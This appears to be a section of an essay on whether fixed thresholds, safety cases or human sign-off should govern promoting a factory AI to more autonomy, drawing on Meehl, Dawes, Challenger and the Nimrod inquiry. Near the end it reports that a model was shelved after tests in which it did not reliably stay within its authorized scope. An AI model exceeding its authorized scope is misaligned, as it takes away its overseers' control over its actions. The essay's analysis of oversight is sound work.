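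### Do simple rules predict better than experts?

Another argument for gates comes from psychology. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical rules, for example about which patients would recover. The rules did at least as well every time. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl cites an analysis of 136 such studies. The experts did better in no more than 5 percent of them, and many of the others were close to ties.

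Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a typical comparison in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), in which a rule and 29 human judges used a personality questionnaire to tell whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. The rule added three of the patient's scores, subtracted two others and diagnosed psychosis if the result was 45 or more. It was right for 70 percent of patients, while the judges averaged 62 percent and the best of them reached 67 percent. One reason for the gap is that a rule always gives the same answer for the same scores, while a person's answer can vary with fatigue or recent experience.

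Dawes found, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, that even rules with rough weights, or equal weights for every factor, predicted better than experts' intuition. This partly answers the complaint that a company's indicators are crude. A company ranking five versions of its AI could add up each version's standardised scores for inspection results, planted errors and near misses, and the ranking might well be better than a manager's impression.

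But a good ranking doesn't show whether the best version is good enough. Dawes's finding is about how to weight the factors, not where to put the threshold. The 45-point cutoff worked because researchers had chosen it using patients whose diagnoses they knew. Nobody has compared factories that promoted their AI at 85 percent approval with factories that waited for 95. A formula also works only if its factors are related to the outcome, and an approval rate from careless reviewers may not be.

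In some areas, experts seem to do as well as statistical methods, according to *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a researcher's annotated reading list.

Experts do have an advantage when they know something the rule leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. In a factory, an engineer might know that someone fitted the wrong temperature sensor yesterday. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accept such exceptions but warn that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many of them and make its predictions worse overall. A company should therefore be wary of letting managers overrule a failed gate. Overruling a passed gate is less risky, because a mistake usually adds only some extra weeks of review.

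### Objections to numerical gates

#### An arbitrary number can look like evidence

Feynman reports that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, which would mean one loss in 300 years of daily launches. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* attributes wide differences between such estimates to political pressure and a lack of hard data. A figure like "85 percent" could mislead a company's board in the same way, because few people in the room will ask where it came from.

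The best reply to the objection that thresholds are arbitrary is that an arbitrary limit can still be useful. There is no special safety reason to set a speed limit at 50 km/h rather than 49, but drivers know the limit in advance and the police can enforce it. Without a number, the manager still applies a standard, but nobody else can see it. This is a good reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't show that the chosen threshold is safe. A company should record who chose it, from what data, and when the choice will next be reviewed. Setting the date in advance matters because a review that begins just after the AI has failed to meet the threshold will tend to lower it.

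A gate can require good evidence as well as a good score. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, tested this in a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The AI wrote a program that generated the part's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks. Conventional software then calculated the stresses by dividing the part into a mesh of small elements. The stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that a finer mesh would give the same result. Tan's rules, set before the run, required this evidence, so the stress criteria didn't pass and went to an engineer for judgement. This is a single study run by its own author, but it shows how a rule can stop people from accepting a favourable number too quickly.

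#### Rare, severe harms don't appear in the count

An AI with an excellent approval rate and no accidents can still cause a fire. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Feynman comparing NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

A defender of gates can reply that the company should also count near misses and allow no dangerous ones. The O-ring damage shows that such warning signs can appear years before an accident. But engineers can only count the signs they have thought of, so the factory still needs its independent safety functions.

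#### A passed gate creates pressure to promote

If the threshold is 85 percent and the AI reaches it, a manager who refuses to move it to the next stage has to explain why, and the engineers' bad feeling about it will sound weak next to a passed test. Vaughan found a similar effect at NASA, where people who had followed all the rules were convinced that they had done everything possible for safety. The investigation into the Columbia accident also found that following rules had taken precedence over engineers' expertise.

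A company can reduce the pressure by describing the gate as a minimum and keeping the AI at its current level until somebody makes a written case for promotion. The person who wants to promote it then has to give reasons, rather than the person who objects. This only partly solves the problem, because a company that has announced a target and planned its staffing around it will still be disappointed by a refusal, and people can still game the indicators to reach the target.

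### The alternative: a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators require one for offshore oil platforms, for example. The operator states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. An independent reviewer then looks for gaps.

Suppose the main claim is that, for the next three months, the AI can safely change recipes for familiar boards on one oven without approval. Engineers will still review a random 10 percent of the changes.

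| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rarely writes a wrong recipe | Technicians tested 750 of its recipes on trial boards and found no bad joints | The trial boards may differ from real ones |
| Engineers agree with its recipes | A direct approval rate of 98 percent, from reviewers who caught 24 of 30 planted errors | Reviewers miss about one error in five |
| A wrong recipe does limited damage | Software blocks changes of more than 5 °C from the last approved recipe | Small errors can still weaken joints |
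| The oven can't overheat | Technicians tested the independent cutout last month | A fault may have developed since |
| Engineers can take over | In an unannounced drill, they restored an approved recipe in six minutes | Only one shift took part |

The approval rate is only one item here, and without it the trial boards would still be good evidence that wrong recipes are rare. But the argument would fail without the cutout test, however high the approval rate. A points system could hide this difference. If each row were worth 20 points and the AI needed 80, it would pass even if nobody had tested the cutout.

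A safety case also lets a company make better use of a bad result than a numerical gate does. Suppose engineers changed or refused 150 of the AI's 750 recipes, an approval rate of 80 percent. The AI would fail an 85 percent gate and not be promoted. A reviewer of the safety case would ask what went wrong, and might learn that 130 of the 150 were for boards with a heavy connector, which the trial boards didn't have. If 150 of the 750 recipes were for such boards, engineers accepted 580 of the other 600, or 97 percent. The company could then seek the promotion only for boards without the connector. It should first confirm the 97 percent on new recipes, because leaving out failures afterwards raises any approval rate.

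A company can write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous system. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. NASA made the same mistake with its record of safe flights. A safety case needs a critical reviewer, and a few fixed thresholds would make it harder to argue away bad evidence.

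### Requiring both a threshold and a signature

Under Weber and Taneja's rule, an AI needs both a passed gate and a person's authorization. A simple calculation shows what a second requirement adds. Suppose 100 AI systems apply for promotion, of which 80 are ready and 20 aren't. The gate passes 90 percent of the ready ones and 30 percent of the others. A manager who judges without seeing the gate's result would approve 95 percent of the ready ones and 40 percent of the others. If the gate and the manager make their mistakes independently, the results are:

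| What promotion requires | Ready systems promoted | Unready systems promoted |
|---|---|---|
| A passed gate | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| The manager's approval | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Both | 68 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Either one | 80 of 80 | 12 of 20 |

Requiring both delays a few more good systems but stops most of the bad ones. But if the manager can waive a failed gate, the gate no longer constrains the decision and the second row applies. The manager should therefore be able to refuse a system that passes the gate, but not waive a failed gate.

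The benefit also depends on independent judgement. If managers see that the AI has passed and approve 90 percent of the unready systems that reach them, five or six get through, almost as many as with the gate alone. Managers could write down their own assessment before they see the score. Tan mentions this kind of precaution and also asks for a record of the evidence the person consulted and the reasons for the decision. He notes that a signature proves that an authorized person accepted the result, not that the result is correct.

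The proposals differ mainly in what they add to the score:

| Proposal | Fixed conditions | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wei, June | Approval, intervention and accident thresholds | Nobody named |
| Wei, August | A minimum for each part of the governance loop | An overall assessment and an independent audit |
| Weber and Taneja | Limits on the correction rate | A recorded authorization |
| Tan | Checks chosen separately for each piece of work | A named person decides where no automatic check is adequate |

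Tan's framework covers individual pieces of engineering work, not the promotion of an AI, but its central idea applies to both. The company chooses an acceptance method that suits the decision and states in advance what happens if the evidence is insufficient. For most factory decisions, a sensible rule would combine a few thresholds that nobody in the plant can waive, a short safety case, and a named person who can still refuse.

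### Do stated gates hold under pressure?

Two AI companies faced this test in 2026, with different results. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This shows that a company can remove a gate it has set for itself, a risk the third premise implies. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI was shelving the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. If the report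 is right, a company can hold back a product despite commercial pressure. This is weaker evidence for gates, though, because a company can also withhold a model on judgement alone, without a threshold fixed in advance.

A factory also has competitors, but it can give somebody else control of the threshold more easily than an AI company can. A customer could write into its contract that engineers must approve every recipe change until the AI meets certain conditions, and an insurer or the company's headquarters could set a similar requirement. A factory also loses less by refusing to promote the AI, because the line keeps running while engineers continue their reviews, whereas an AI company that pauses may have nothing new to sell. And a factory makes the same kinds of decisions thousands of times, so it can check whether meeting the threshold predicts good results and correct the threshold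 on a planned date.
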